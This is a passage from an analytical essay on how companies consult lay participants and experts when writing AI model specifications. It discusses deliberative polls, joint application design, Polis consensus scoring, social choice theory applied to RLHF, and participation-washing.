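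Real surveys show gaps of this kind. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports what people in four countries thought about chatbots after a weekend of discussion. In Brazil, 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they like within the law. Only 38% agreed that informed users should be able to use them in any way they like "including romantic relationships", and 78% wanted developers to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. So at least 42% of the Brazilian participants must have supported both complete freedom within the law and a limit on it.

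Some of them may not have thought of romance when they read the general statement. Others may have believed that users have a right to try such conversations but that companies need not provide them. After discussion, the gap between the first two answers shrank only from 28 percentage points to 26 in Brazil, but from 24 to 10 in Germany and from 20 to 10 in Spain.

A developer that had asked only the general question in Brazil would have concluded that the public wanted few limits. This is a particular risk for Meta because it looks for forum topics broad enough to affect a whole category of governance rather than one product. People tend to discuss such topics in terms of principles, so the organisers have to supply specific cases.

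### The Stanford polls on chatbots and agents

The weekend discussion in Brazil was part of a series of deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run with Meta and, more recently, with other companies. Three of the polls were about AI behaviour.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave towards users |
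| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Memory, personalisation and human-like behaviour in AI agents |
| November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Which tasks agents should do, and with what safeguards |

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as booking a flight, as well as answering questions.

Participants in the 2023 poll received a briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They alternated between small video discussions moderated by software and sessions in which experts answered the groups' questions. They filled in the same survey before and after. A control group of 1,108 people took the survey both times but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

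Some opinions changed considerably. Before the event, 34% of the Americans wanted a chatbot to remind users in every answer that it is a machine, and afterwards 19% did. Opposition to using people's past conversations without informing them rose from 36% to 52% in the United States and from 43% to 57% in Brazil. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be human-like rose from 38% to 54%.

The participants also learned something, but not much about how chatbots work. The proportion of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40% to 60%. But afterwards, fewer than half in each country correctly answered the survey question on how chatbots work, and the Brazilians did slightly worse than before.

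This ignorance hardly matters for the question about reminders, since anyone can imagine how annoying they would be. It matters more for a proposal that chatbots should take their information mainly from globally recognised authorities. A model that answers without a search tool relies on patterns from its training, so its developer cannot simply switch it to different sources. Someone who pictures a chatbot looking up each answer in a library may think the proposal is easy to carry out.

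The 2024 poll moved on to AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about this and can control it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, adds that participants preferred to actively choose whether to use memory rather than have it on by default. Afterwards, they understood some facts about AI better but still had difficulty with technical points such as hallucination.

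For the 2025 poll, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants would rather tell an agent about their customs than have it guess from their location or language. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

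### What a change of opinion can show

People's answers to the second survey may be what they really think, and their first answers a rough draft. But the change alone doesn't prove this, because people also change their answers for no particular reason.

To help separate the two, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's average change from the participants' on 36 survey items in each of the four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, whereas about seven would be expected by chance if the forum had no effect. So the forum changed opinions on some items but had no detectable effect on most. The largest change was in Brazil, where support for using past conversations without informing users fell by 1.1 points on an eleven-point scale.

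Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part and completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the controls. This weakens the comparison because people who gave up a weekend may differ from those who didn't. German participants, for example, started more than a point below the controls in their support for unrestricted use including romance. They then moved about half a point towards the controls, but some of that shift might have happened without any discussion.

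In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether people in the same poll kept their positions relative to one another. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone stays in the same order and around 0 if the second order is unrelated to the first. For the typical question, it was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among participants.

The control group heard no arguments. If one member was keener than another on letting chatbots tell offensive jokes in the first survey, a correlation of 0.385 means that person would still be keener in the second survey about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the participants, the figure was about 66%.

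The controls' answers were therefore quite unstable, which could mean that many of them had no settled view or that they clicked carelessly. Participants' answers changed more than the controls' did on 41 of the 44 questions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participants may have reconsidered their views, but a confusing briefing could also have changed their answers.

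*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of participants in a Taiwanese deliberation on AI governance changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. We can't attribute all of that change to the discussion, because we don't know from this figure how many participants would have answered differently the second time anyway.

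In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier Stanford polls, including 34 from the 2023 poll on chatbots, while a control group talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average and tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The travel conversations showed no such pattern.

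If a ten-minute chat shifts people's views in the same direction as a weekend with other citizens, much of the effect may come from hearing the standard arguments. Those arguments may be good, or the briefings and the models may share a bias. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into a briefing and that no choice is completely free of bias. Unlike the chats, the discussions with other people brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

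*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives organisers a good reason to keep asking real people instead of having a model predict what an informed public would think. It tested such predictions against a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 AI agents from real respondents' survey records and had them read both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's original opinions nor the way these changed. Because the agents were already wrong at the start, the experiment reveals little about how real people form their views.

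Opinions about AI also go out of date. Someone who decided in 2023 how a chatbot should use past conversations was not thinking of an agent that can read her email and pay her bills. Hewitt and colleagues expect that many of the polls they used will soon need replacing.

### Recognising good behaviour

An advocate of public consultation could reply that this technical ignorance doesn't matter. Passengers don't understand gearboxes, but they know when a bus driver brakes too hard. Similarly, a lay participant only needs to see what a chatbot does and say whether she likes it. Asking people to rank answers and letting them try a draft rule on a live model both rely on this idea.

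The reply is convincing for much of a chatbot's behaviour. A person can tell whether an answer was rude, ignored her question or went on too long, and on these matters there is little more to know than her reaction. The reply is weaker when the important effects don't appear in the conversation she sees.

Some failures are too rare for most participants to see. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If 1,000 participants each read 20 different conversations, they will come across about two examples, and the rest of the group can easily outvote whoever finds them. The organiser can look for such cases and show them to everyone, which lets participants judge how bad the advice is, but they still can't tell from their own reading how often it occurs.

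Other effects take months or years to appear. In the 2023 poll, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose during the event in all four countries, though by only 0.1 points in Brazil. In the 2024 poll, approval of a similar statement fell. The countries were different, so both groups could be right, but neither could find out in a few days. Researchers would have to follow lonely users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

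Discussion may even draw attention away from slow effects. Goyal and colleagues also analysed a 2021 poll on American politics and found that opinions followed the views expressed in a group more closely when speakers supported them with examples or anecdotes. This is only a correlation, but it is easier to tell a moving story about a widower who enjoyed last night's conversation than about a gradual loss of friends.

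The hardest effects to judge are those that people don't notice as they happen. Hewitt and colleagues asked participants how accurate, compelling and enjoyable their model was. The ratings differed considerably, with DeepSeek-V3 doing well and GPT-5 doing worse than the others on most measures, but the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's opinions. A developer would have learned very little from these ratings about which model was influencing participants.

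The approval step that participants wanted in 2025 has a similar limit. A user who has to approve a loan application can see the amount and the bank's name, but not that the agent passed over a cheaper loan, so she may approve a bad choice without knowing it.

### Lay participants, domain experts or both

Whom to ask depends on what it would take to answer the question well.

| Question | Whom to ask | Reason |
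|---|---|---|
| How often should a chatbot remind users that it is a machine? | Lay participants | They know when a reminder becomes a nuisance |
| Should it remember past conversations by default? | Lay participants, once they know what the company stores | They are giving up the privacy and getting the convenience |
| Which medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly? | Domain experts | The answer is a medical fact |
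| Which remarks suggest that a user may be suicidal? | Domain experts | Someone without training may miss an indirect sign |
| How hard should a chatbot press a user who has stopped taking medicine? | Both | It depends on the danger and on how much people value being left alone |
| Should it discourage a lonely user from talking to it for hours every day? | Both, with long-term research | Neither group can see the effects in advance |

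The West German energy forums show a way to handle questions that involve both facts and values. Experts assessed the facts about each policy and lay participants supplied the values, so nobody had to vote on an engineering question. For the man with the tablets, a pharmacist could say what is likely to happen if he stops taking each kind of medicine. Lay participants could then decide how serious a danger has to be before the assistant raises it without being asked.

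The division is not exact. A doctor who says that a patient "needs" a medicine is partly judging which risks are worth taking, and a patient who has lived with the dizziness for a year knows something about it that the doctor may not. It therefore helps to have both in the room for at least part of the time, so that the patient can question the word "needs". The workshop would also need someone who has tested the model, because neither a pharmacist nor a patient can say whether it will reliably distinguish an epilepsy drug from a hay-fever tablet when the user misspells the name.

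## Who speaks for the people affected, and what happens when they disagree?

A pharmacist and a patient can divide the work on a rule about medicines, but somebody has to decide which pharmacist and which patient to invite. This choice is fairly easy in joint application design (JAD), because the users are known. A hospital designing an admissions screen, for example, knows who will use it and can choose participants from a staff list.

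Carmel and colleagues report that JAD organisers want the people the organisation can least spare, and every relevant area of expertise, in the room so that no question is left unresolved for lack of knowledge or authority. In practice, most participants were low- and middle-level managers, whom North American companies presumed to have the power to decide. Other staff came only if the facilitator had enough influence to get them invited.

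This is how JAD sessions filled up with managers who could not list the fields on a form. Carmel and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of confidence in front-line workers that was often unjustified. At the hospital, the billing supervisor has the authority to accept a new procedure, but a clerk may be the one who knows what happens to a record with 999 in the policy box. An organiser with room for only one of them has to do without either the supervisor's authority or the clerk's knowledge.

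### Competence or a right to take part

Participatory design assumes that the people who do the work are the best judges of how to improve it, and its workshops often leave managers out. This was practical in Scandinavia because agreements between employers and workers gave ordinary staff a share in project decisions. Without such an agreement, a workshop of nurses could produce an excellent design that nobody had to accept.

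| | JAD | Participatory design |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A better system, sooner | A better workplace, over which workers have more control |
| Participants | People chosen for competence, in practice often managers | Operational staff, who take part as of right |
| Leader | A facilitator who controls the meeting | Designers who try to work as equals and also give technical advice |
| Techniques | A fixed agenda and detailed manuals | Games, cardboard models, prototypes and visits to other workplaces |
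| End of a session | When the time runs out | When the participants are satisfied |

Designers in the Scandinavian tradition also try to learn the work themselves. Some took jobs as clerks in a library before designing a system for it.

AI projects borrow from both traditions. They consult therapists for their expertise, and the public because people have a right to a say. But companies usually give the public less power in these consultations than a nurse has in a JAD session.

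### How much influence participants have

Mumford's scale, which runs from consultative design (users only inform) through representative design (they influence decisions) to consensus design (they are responsible), helps to describe that power. AI projects fit it roughly as follows:

| Project | Nearest degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Consultative | People ranked answers, and OpenAI decided what to change |
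| Anthropic's public constitution | Between consultative and representative | Votes determined the ranking of statements, but researchers chose the cutoff and the final wording |
| OpenAI's mental-health workshops | Representative at most | Experts drafted rules and voted on them, but OpenAI's use of the rules is unknown |
| Student rules for a design course | Representative, with some features of consensus | Students led the workshops and tested the rules, but researchers changed some drafts and the instructor adopted them |

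"Representative" has a different meaning here than in statistics. A survey whose sample exactly matches the population in age, sex and income is still consultative if the company is free to ignore the results.

Participants in most AI projects also lack a mandate. Nurses who dislike what a colleague agreed to in a JAD session can tell her so. A woman recruited by a survey firm to fill a quota for her age and region doesn't answer to other women her age, who won't know she took part. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest letting stakeholders elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Either would create a mandate, but a developer would first have to decide who gets a vote.

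Mumford's scale does not help with that, because a general-purpose chatbot is a product. As Carmel and colleagues point out, the scale deals with systems built for a particular organisation rather than products for sale.

### A model without a membership list

Suppose a company wants 1,000 people to help decide how its chatbot should behave. Its current users are the easiest to reach, and they know from experience what annoys them. But if the company recruited only current users, it would miss anyone who stopped using the chatbot after a bad experience.

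It would also miss people who are affected by a chatbot without using it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer's chatbot summarises, a man whose phone number a neighbour asks a chatbot to find, and the wife of someone who talks to one every night. No list of such people exists. Charities and unions could find some of them, but the choice of charities would influence the result. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals may need someone to represent them.

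Random selection prevents the company from picking people it expects to be friendly. But it requires something to select from, such as a population register, and people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline. Quotas correct for some of these differences by matching the sample to the population on a few characteristics. They don't correct for characteristics the organiser didn't think of, and they don't help small groups much. In a sample of 1,000, about ten participants would have a condition that affects 1% of people, even if the question was how to advise people with that condition.

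A company that samples people worldwide also has to decide whether people or countries should count equally. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a proportional sample of 1,000 would include about 40 Americans and almost certainly nobody from Iceland. In OpenAI's survey, US residents made up about a third of the sample, and the company lists its English-reading requirement as a source of bias. If Icelanders need the chatbot to respect a local custom, the company would have to recruit them deliberately to find out.

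Some organisers issue an open invitation instead. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taiwanese consultation on Uber that used the voting software of the same name. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers through their groups and reached the general public through Facebook, partly with paid advertisements. Close to 2,000 people took part. The open invitation worked reasonably well because everyone knew which groups were in dispute. In a consultation about a chatbot, the organisers may not know who the opposing sides are until people start to vote.

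Citizens' Track on AI calls for everyone affected to inform a community's decisions about AI. A town considering an AI system for its schools can at least start with its residents. But the same model may serve thousands of towns, and they may want different things from it.

### A majority or support across groups

Unlike a JAD sponsor, an AI company has no special standing to settle a dispute among members of the public about which rule is right. If it wants to decide by the participants' votes, it has to choose how to combine them.

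Suppose 100 people, 20 of whom belong to a small religion, vote on two rules for a chatbot's jokes about that religion. Rule A lets the chatbot joke about anything in the religion if a user asks. Rule B allows jokes about its customs but not about its sacred figures. People vote on each rule separately, so they can support both.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, group of 80 | 75 | 56 |
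| Agree, group of 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 77 | 70 |
| Polis score | 76/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

A simple count puts rule A first, but the Polis score that Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus" puts rule B first. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of people who agree and divides the total by the number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the groups' results together, so very low support in one group pulls the whole score down, however popular the rule is elsewhere.

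The formula is meant to protect minorities, and rule B looks fairer here because the jokes are about the 20. But the formula would protect the 20 equally if they wanted the chatbot to promote a conspiracy theory, so someone still has to judge whether a group has a good claim to special protection.

If nobody abstained, more people also voted against rule B (30) than against rule A (23). One vote in the smaller group changes rule B's score almost four times as much as one vote in the larger group. *Community by Design* (2025) describes the formula as useful but "largely ad hoc", and mentions other methods in which a group's weight grows more slowly than its size. Weighting each group by the square root of its size would give the group of 80 twice the weight of the group of 20. Average support would then be about 66% for rule A and 70% for rule B, so B would still win narrowly.

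### What a score leaves out

The result depends heavily on how the software groups people. In the example, the groups follow religion, but Polis forms groups from the votes on all the statements. It places people who vote alike near one another on a map, then divides the map into two to five clusters.

Suppose the main division in the conversation had been over privacy, and each of the two groups had 50 people, ten of them members of the religion. Rule A might then get 39 votes in one group and 38 in the other, and rule B 35 in each. Rule A would win, with a score of about 0.58 to rule B's 0.48, even though the 100 people and their votes were the same as before.

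This problem also arises in practice. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. One reason for the differences is that Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each update from the previous one. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but could not reproduce the reported groups from the data Polis makes available.

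The extra 1 and 2 in the formula make the score misleading when few people have seen a statement. If a group casts no votes, the formula gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, for that group. A rule C that 75 of the 80 support and none of the 20 have seen would score about 0.46, almost the same as rule B, which 14 of the 20 actually support. Unseen statements are common. In conversations that accepted many new statements, the median participant voted on only about 15% of those available.

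Organisers also influence what people can vote on. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, although the share was lower in a typical conversation. A high score therefore means that a statement did well among those that moderators did not reject.

Finally, the score doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Fourteen members of the religion may support rule B because they like it, or because they expect rule A otherwise. Small and colleagues wanted to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would help distinguish mild objections from serious ones.

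### Do bland statements win?

A rule that few people object to will score well even if it is useless. Suppose the 100 people also vote on "The chatbot should treat religion with respect", and 78 of the 80 and 19 of the 20 agree. Its score is about 0.88, far above rule B's. But supporters of either rule could cite it in their favour, and an engineer would still not know which jokes to allow.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vaguer statements win more support across groups. They used four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. A language model invented cases to which each statement might apply, and simulated people with different backgrounds judged whether the statement allowed or ruled out each case. A statement counted as more ambiguous the more these judgements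 differed.

Ambiguous statements did not win more support across the two opinion groups in any of the conversations. Dong and colleagues also looked at statements written by the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator from Google DeepMind. As these statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed.

The ambiguity measure is only moderately reliable. In the one test against human judges, on 20 university speech policies, the rank correlation was 0.48. The study also doesn't fully address the worry about blandness, because a statement can be clear, like "The chatbot should not insult users", without resolving anything people were arguing about.

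Specific proposals can also win broad support. In the Taiwanese consultation, supporters and opponents of Uber agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. A developer should therefore check whether each popular statement would change what the model does in a disputed case, rather than assume from its ranking that it is wise or empty.

### A veto for groups of any size

Polis protects only the groups that its software finds. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives every set of people veto power in proportion to its size, so it doesn't need to find groups first.

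In the example, 18 members of the religion, or 18% of the voters, oppose rule A. They could block it if they all preferred the same set of alternatives to it, and that set made up more than 82% of the possible rules. For a group of 40 people, the set would need to make up more than 60%. The smaller the group, the lower its members must rank a rule to be able to block it.

The outcome then depends on which rules count as possible. Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing them from a language model or another source that the voters broadly accept. If that source mostly produced rules that allowed even cruder jokes than rule A, the 18 would rank rule A fairly high and lose their veto. The method has also had only a limited test, in which ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of imaginary voters.

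A developer could avoid choosing a single winner by giving each group some rules in the specification. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a set of opinions and concludes that no strategy can optimise total approval, fair representation, consensus, coverage of different views and lack of repetition at once. A set of opinions can include both sides of an argument, but a specification that contained both rule A and rule B would leave the model to choose between them whenever someone asked for a joke about a sacred figure.

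### Three options and three winners

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. One of its basic findings is that reasonable methods can produce different decisions from the same preferences, even when nobody makes a mistake.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options that could apply to the retired bus driver's question. When a user mentions drinking every evening, a chatbot could ignore the remark, ask about it, or advise the user to drink less.

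| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ignore | Ask | Advise |
| 4 | Ignore | Advise | Ask |
| 9 | Ask | Advise | Ignore |
| 4 | Advise | Ignore | Ask |
| 2 | Advise | Ask | Ignore |

Here are three well-known ways to pick a winner:

- **Borda count:** Each first choice earns two points and each second choice one. "Advise" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "Ask" and 20 for "Ignore".
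- **Instant runoff:** The option with the fewest first choices drops out. That is "Advise", with six. "Ignore" then beats "Ask" by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs:** This method compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer "Ignore" to "Ask", "Ask" to "Advise", and "Advise" to "Ignore", so they go round in a circle. The method breaks the circle by dropping the narrowest result, "Ignore" over "Ask", and "Ask" wins.

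A company that wanted any of these answers could pick the method that produces it and truthfully say the public had voted. This is a good reason to choose the method before seeing the votes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can avoid every such difficulty. His requirements were modest. The method should work whatever rankings people submit, and the group ranking should never be circular. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, so that opinions about "Advise" cannot affect whether "Ask" beats "Ignore". Arrow showed that the only method that meets all these requirements is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

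Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from the theorem, that a voting method has to relax the last property and let opinions about a third option matter to some extent. Voting can still be useful, and some methods can still be better than others. The theorem doesn't directly cover votes like those on the two religious rules, where people approve or reject each rule without ranking them.

### The vote inside the training

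A developer may not avoid these problems by choosing not to hold a vote. Conitzer and colleagues argue that many developers already hold one without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people pick the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. If people disagree, the score has to combine their opinions somehow.

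Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a scoring model free to give each answer any score, the method ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count does. Real training uses far less data, so the match is only approximate. The result still suggests that a chatbot trained on those 23 people's preferences would tend to advise users to drink less. That option has the fewest first choices, but only four people put it last. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours answers nobody minds over answers that some people love and others hate.

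The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models often produce. Suppose someone adds a slightly reworded version of "Ask", and 12 people prefer the original while 11 prefer the copy. Each voter now gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. The original "Ask" gets 36 points and "Advise" gets 35, so "Ask" becomes the winner even though nobody's views on drinking have changed.

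Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose the voting method openly. For example, several people could rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings using a stated rule before training the scoring model on the result. The researchers expect this to be fairer, to catch more factual mistakes and to make people more willing to accept the system.

Using the median rating instead of the average could discourage exaggeration. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving a 0. With the median, the result stays at 6, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating.

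Later work mostly accepts that alignment involves this kind of choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes up the argument that disagreement will persist and that developers need a principled way to handle it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes maximising total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the jokes example, a developer could require at least half of each group to support a rule. That would eliminate rule A, which only 10% of the smaller group supports.

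A deeper objection is that combined preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people may be unable to compare some options. For example, a woman may be unable to say whether honesty or kindness matters more in a conversation with her dying father. Forcing her to rank the answers would record a preference she does not have. The paper also warns that a single AI system that optimised everyone's combined preferences would concentrate enormous power.

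This objection is strongest against attempts to run society from one set of preferences. A developer deciding only whether a chatbot should mention drinking has to choose something, and a clear voting rule is better than an accidental one. But the objection is still a reason to let people answer "I can't compare these" and to ask whether everyone needs the same chatbot.

### Different behaviour for different people

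Conitzer and colleagues observe that friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Similarly, a chatbot can treat the bus driver and his neighbour differently, whereas the hospital has to settle on one admissions screen.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to customisable behaviour within limits meant to prevent harm. In its report on the survey later that year, OpenAI wrote that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and raised the possibility of several defaults reflecting different values. Its changes at the time focused on preferences that participants shared, and it left their disagreements for later research. Defaults would matter even if users could change everything, because many people never open the settings.

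There are several ways to vary a model's behaviour:

| Approach | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual settings | A user turns off comments about drinking | People may shut out things they need to hear |
| Community defaults | Each country or religious group has its own rules | Communities contain minorities too |
| Several views in one answer | The chatbot sets out three positions on abortion | Someone has to choose the three, and some requests need an action |
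| Random variation | The chatbot sometimes asks about drinking and sometimes does not | Two people with the same problem get different treatment |

Individual settings work best when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If a user wants fewer reminders that the chatbot is a machine, nobody else has much reason to object. If the user wants help finding a neighbour's phone number, the user's preference can't settle the matter, because the neighbour will get the calls. Jokes about religion are somewhere in between. A joke that stays on the user's screen hurts nobody, but the user can post it where members of the religion will see it.

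Halpern and colleagues also warn that a personalised model may narrow what people hear and confirm what they already believe. A person who turns off comments about drinking may be the one who most needs them. A developer could allow the setting but have the chatbot override it when a user describes a medical emergency.

Community defaults move the disagreement inside each community. If the 20 members of the religion had their own version of the chatbot with rule B, six of them would still be subject to a rule they voted against. A teenager who has stopped believing might get the religious version because of where her family lives. Some institutions also need one system for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government, where having two systems could amount to splitting the country in two.

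Random variation is easier to defend for creative work. Halpern and colleagues point out that it stops a model from repeating the same few answers, and a user who asks for a poem loses nothing if another user gets a different one. It would be much harder to justify to patients with chest pain why the assistant tells only some of them to call an ambulance.

### Leaving a question open

When no vote is convincing and people can't go separate ways, a developer could leave the matter out of the specification. But users will still ask for jokes about sacred figures, and the model will either write them or refuse. Without a rule, its behaviour depends on what it learned in training, including the hidden Borda count.

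The hospital's billing supervisor could settle an open issue by calling the insurers, but no such call can settle whether a joke about a prophet is acceptable. A specification could mark that question as open and still give the model a rule to follow in the meantime. It might adopt rule B for a year, record that 30 of the 100 participants opposed it, and include their reasons next to the rule.

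## Who adopts the agreed text, and does it change what the model does?

Someone at the company that makes a chatbot has to adopt rule B on religious jokes before the chatbot can follow it. In joint application design (JAD), the sponsor takes responsibility for adopting the result before the workshop starts. The hospital's chief operating officer agreed to the briefing document, released ten people from their work for three days, and approved the final requirement. She could have rejected the requirement, but that would have wasted 30 working days of staff time, and she would still have needed an admissions screen.

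An AI company that consults the public usually promises only to consider the result. If the company dislikes rule B, it can keep its previous rule and still release its next model on time.

### What guidance asks for and what companies do

Organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI want more than this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analyses 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted to shift some power over decisions towards the people a system affects. Twenty-six also wanted developers to understand the setting in which people would use the system, and 22 wanted them to anticipate risks better.

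The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI systems and interviewed ten of them. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%), to understand their concerns (52%) and to make the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected a say.

Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. For affected people who did not use the system, the figures were 11% and 32%. Respondents who expected a system to affect one of these groups were not detectably more likely to involve that group.

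None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or the people it affected. Management or a customer's management nearly always set the purpose. Outsiders mostly came in later, to try a prototype or test how easy it was to use. By then they could still change details such as the position of a button, but they could not question whether anyone needed the system.

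A JAD sponsor also sets the purpose and limits, so some of this guidance requires more than JAD offered. JAD differs in its timing, because the nurses and clerks designed their screen before the programmers built it.

Seven of the interviewees told Kallina and colleagues that stakeholders' views might conflict with what managers or coworkers already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said it was hard to get coworkers to act on the results.

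These figures are rough. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers relied partly on people's own word that they worked on AI. The interviewees had volunteered and probably cared more about involving stakeholders than their colleagues did, so ordinary practice may be worse. The survey also covered many kinds of AI system and cannot show how the few companies behind the best-known chatbots behave.

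### Participation without power

Suppose the hospital has already bought a chat assistant that never mentions ambulances, and the hospital does not plan to change it. The hospital then invites 20 patients to a workshop on medical emergencies and puts their photograph on its website. The patients may give excellent advice, but the hospital has used them to make it look as if they made the decision.

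Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They also point out that people often contribute to AI systems without credit or pay, for example by labelling data as they use a website, so more participation is not automatically fairer. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also warn that companies can co-opt participation. If a company asks people only how to improve a product, it alone decides whether to build the product at all.

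Academic projects have a similar problem. Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier review of 80 research articles, which found that most of the projects involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives.

Handing the consultation to a public body would not necessarily help either. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) draws on nearly two decades of designing public meetings for local governments, and reports that governments reliably collect people's views and then do little with them, because they gain political power from holding a meeting and hardly any from analysing the results. This is one practitioner's view and is not about AI specifications, but a similar incentive seems to apply to consultations on them.

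One good reply from defenders of consultation is that advice can be useful without being binding. If a therapist teaches a company to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, users benefit even if the therapist has no veto.

Another reason not to make the vote binding is that the company is responsible for the product and may know about dangers that the participants cannot see. OpenAI's refusal to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences is an example. A binding vote would also give power to participants who have no mandate from anyone else.

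These replies show that consultation can be worthwhile. If a company makes the final decision on its rules, it can fairly say that therapists improved them, but not that the public chose them.

A briefing document like JAD's could partly remedy this. Before the workshop, the company could publish which decisions are still open, who will make them and by when, and promise a written reason for every proposal it rejects. The company would keep its veto but find it slightly awkward to use, and participants would know what they were giving up their time for.

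### Who wrote the current specifications

The companies' own staff wrote the main specifications in use or in preparation at the end of 2026. The specifications differ in how much outsiders could say about them, and when.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and several colleagues contributed large parts. Anthropic reports that it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback.

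According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the spec, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. The public can comment through feedback forms, public criticism or organised consultations, and OpenAI says this feedback has led to many changes.

OpenAI's staff were pleasantly surprised at how often they could reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely, an experience a JAD facilitator would recognise. However, they share an employer, as the nurses and clerks do, and writing more precisely may not help people who disagree about religious jokes as much.

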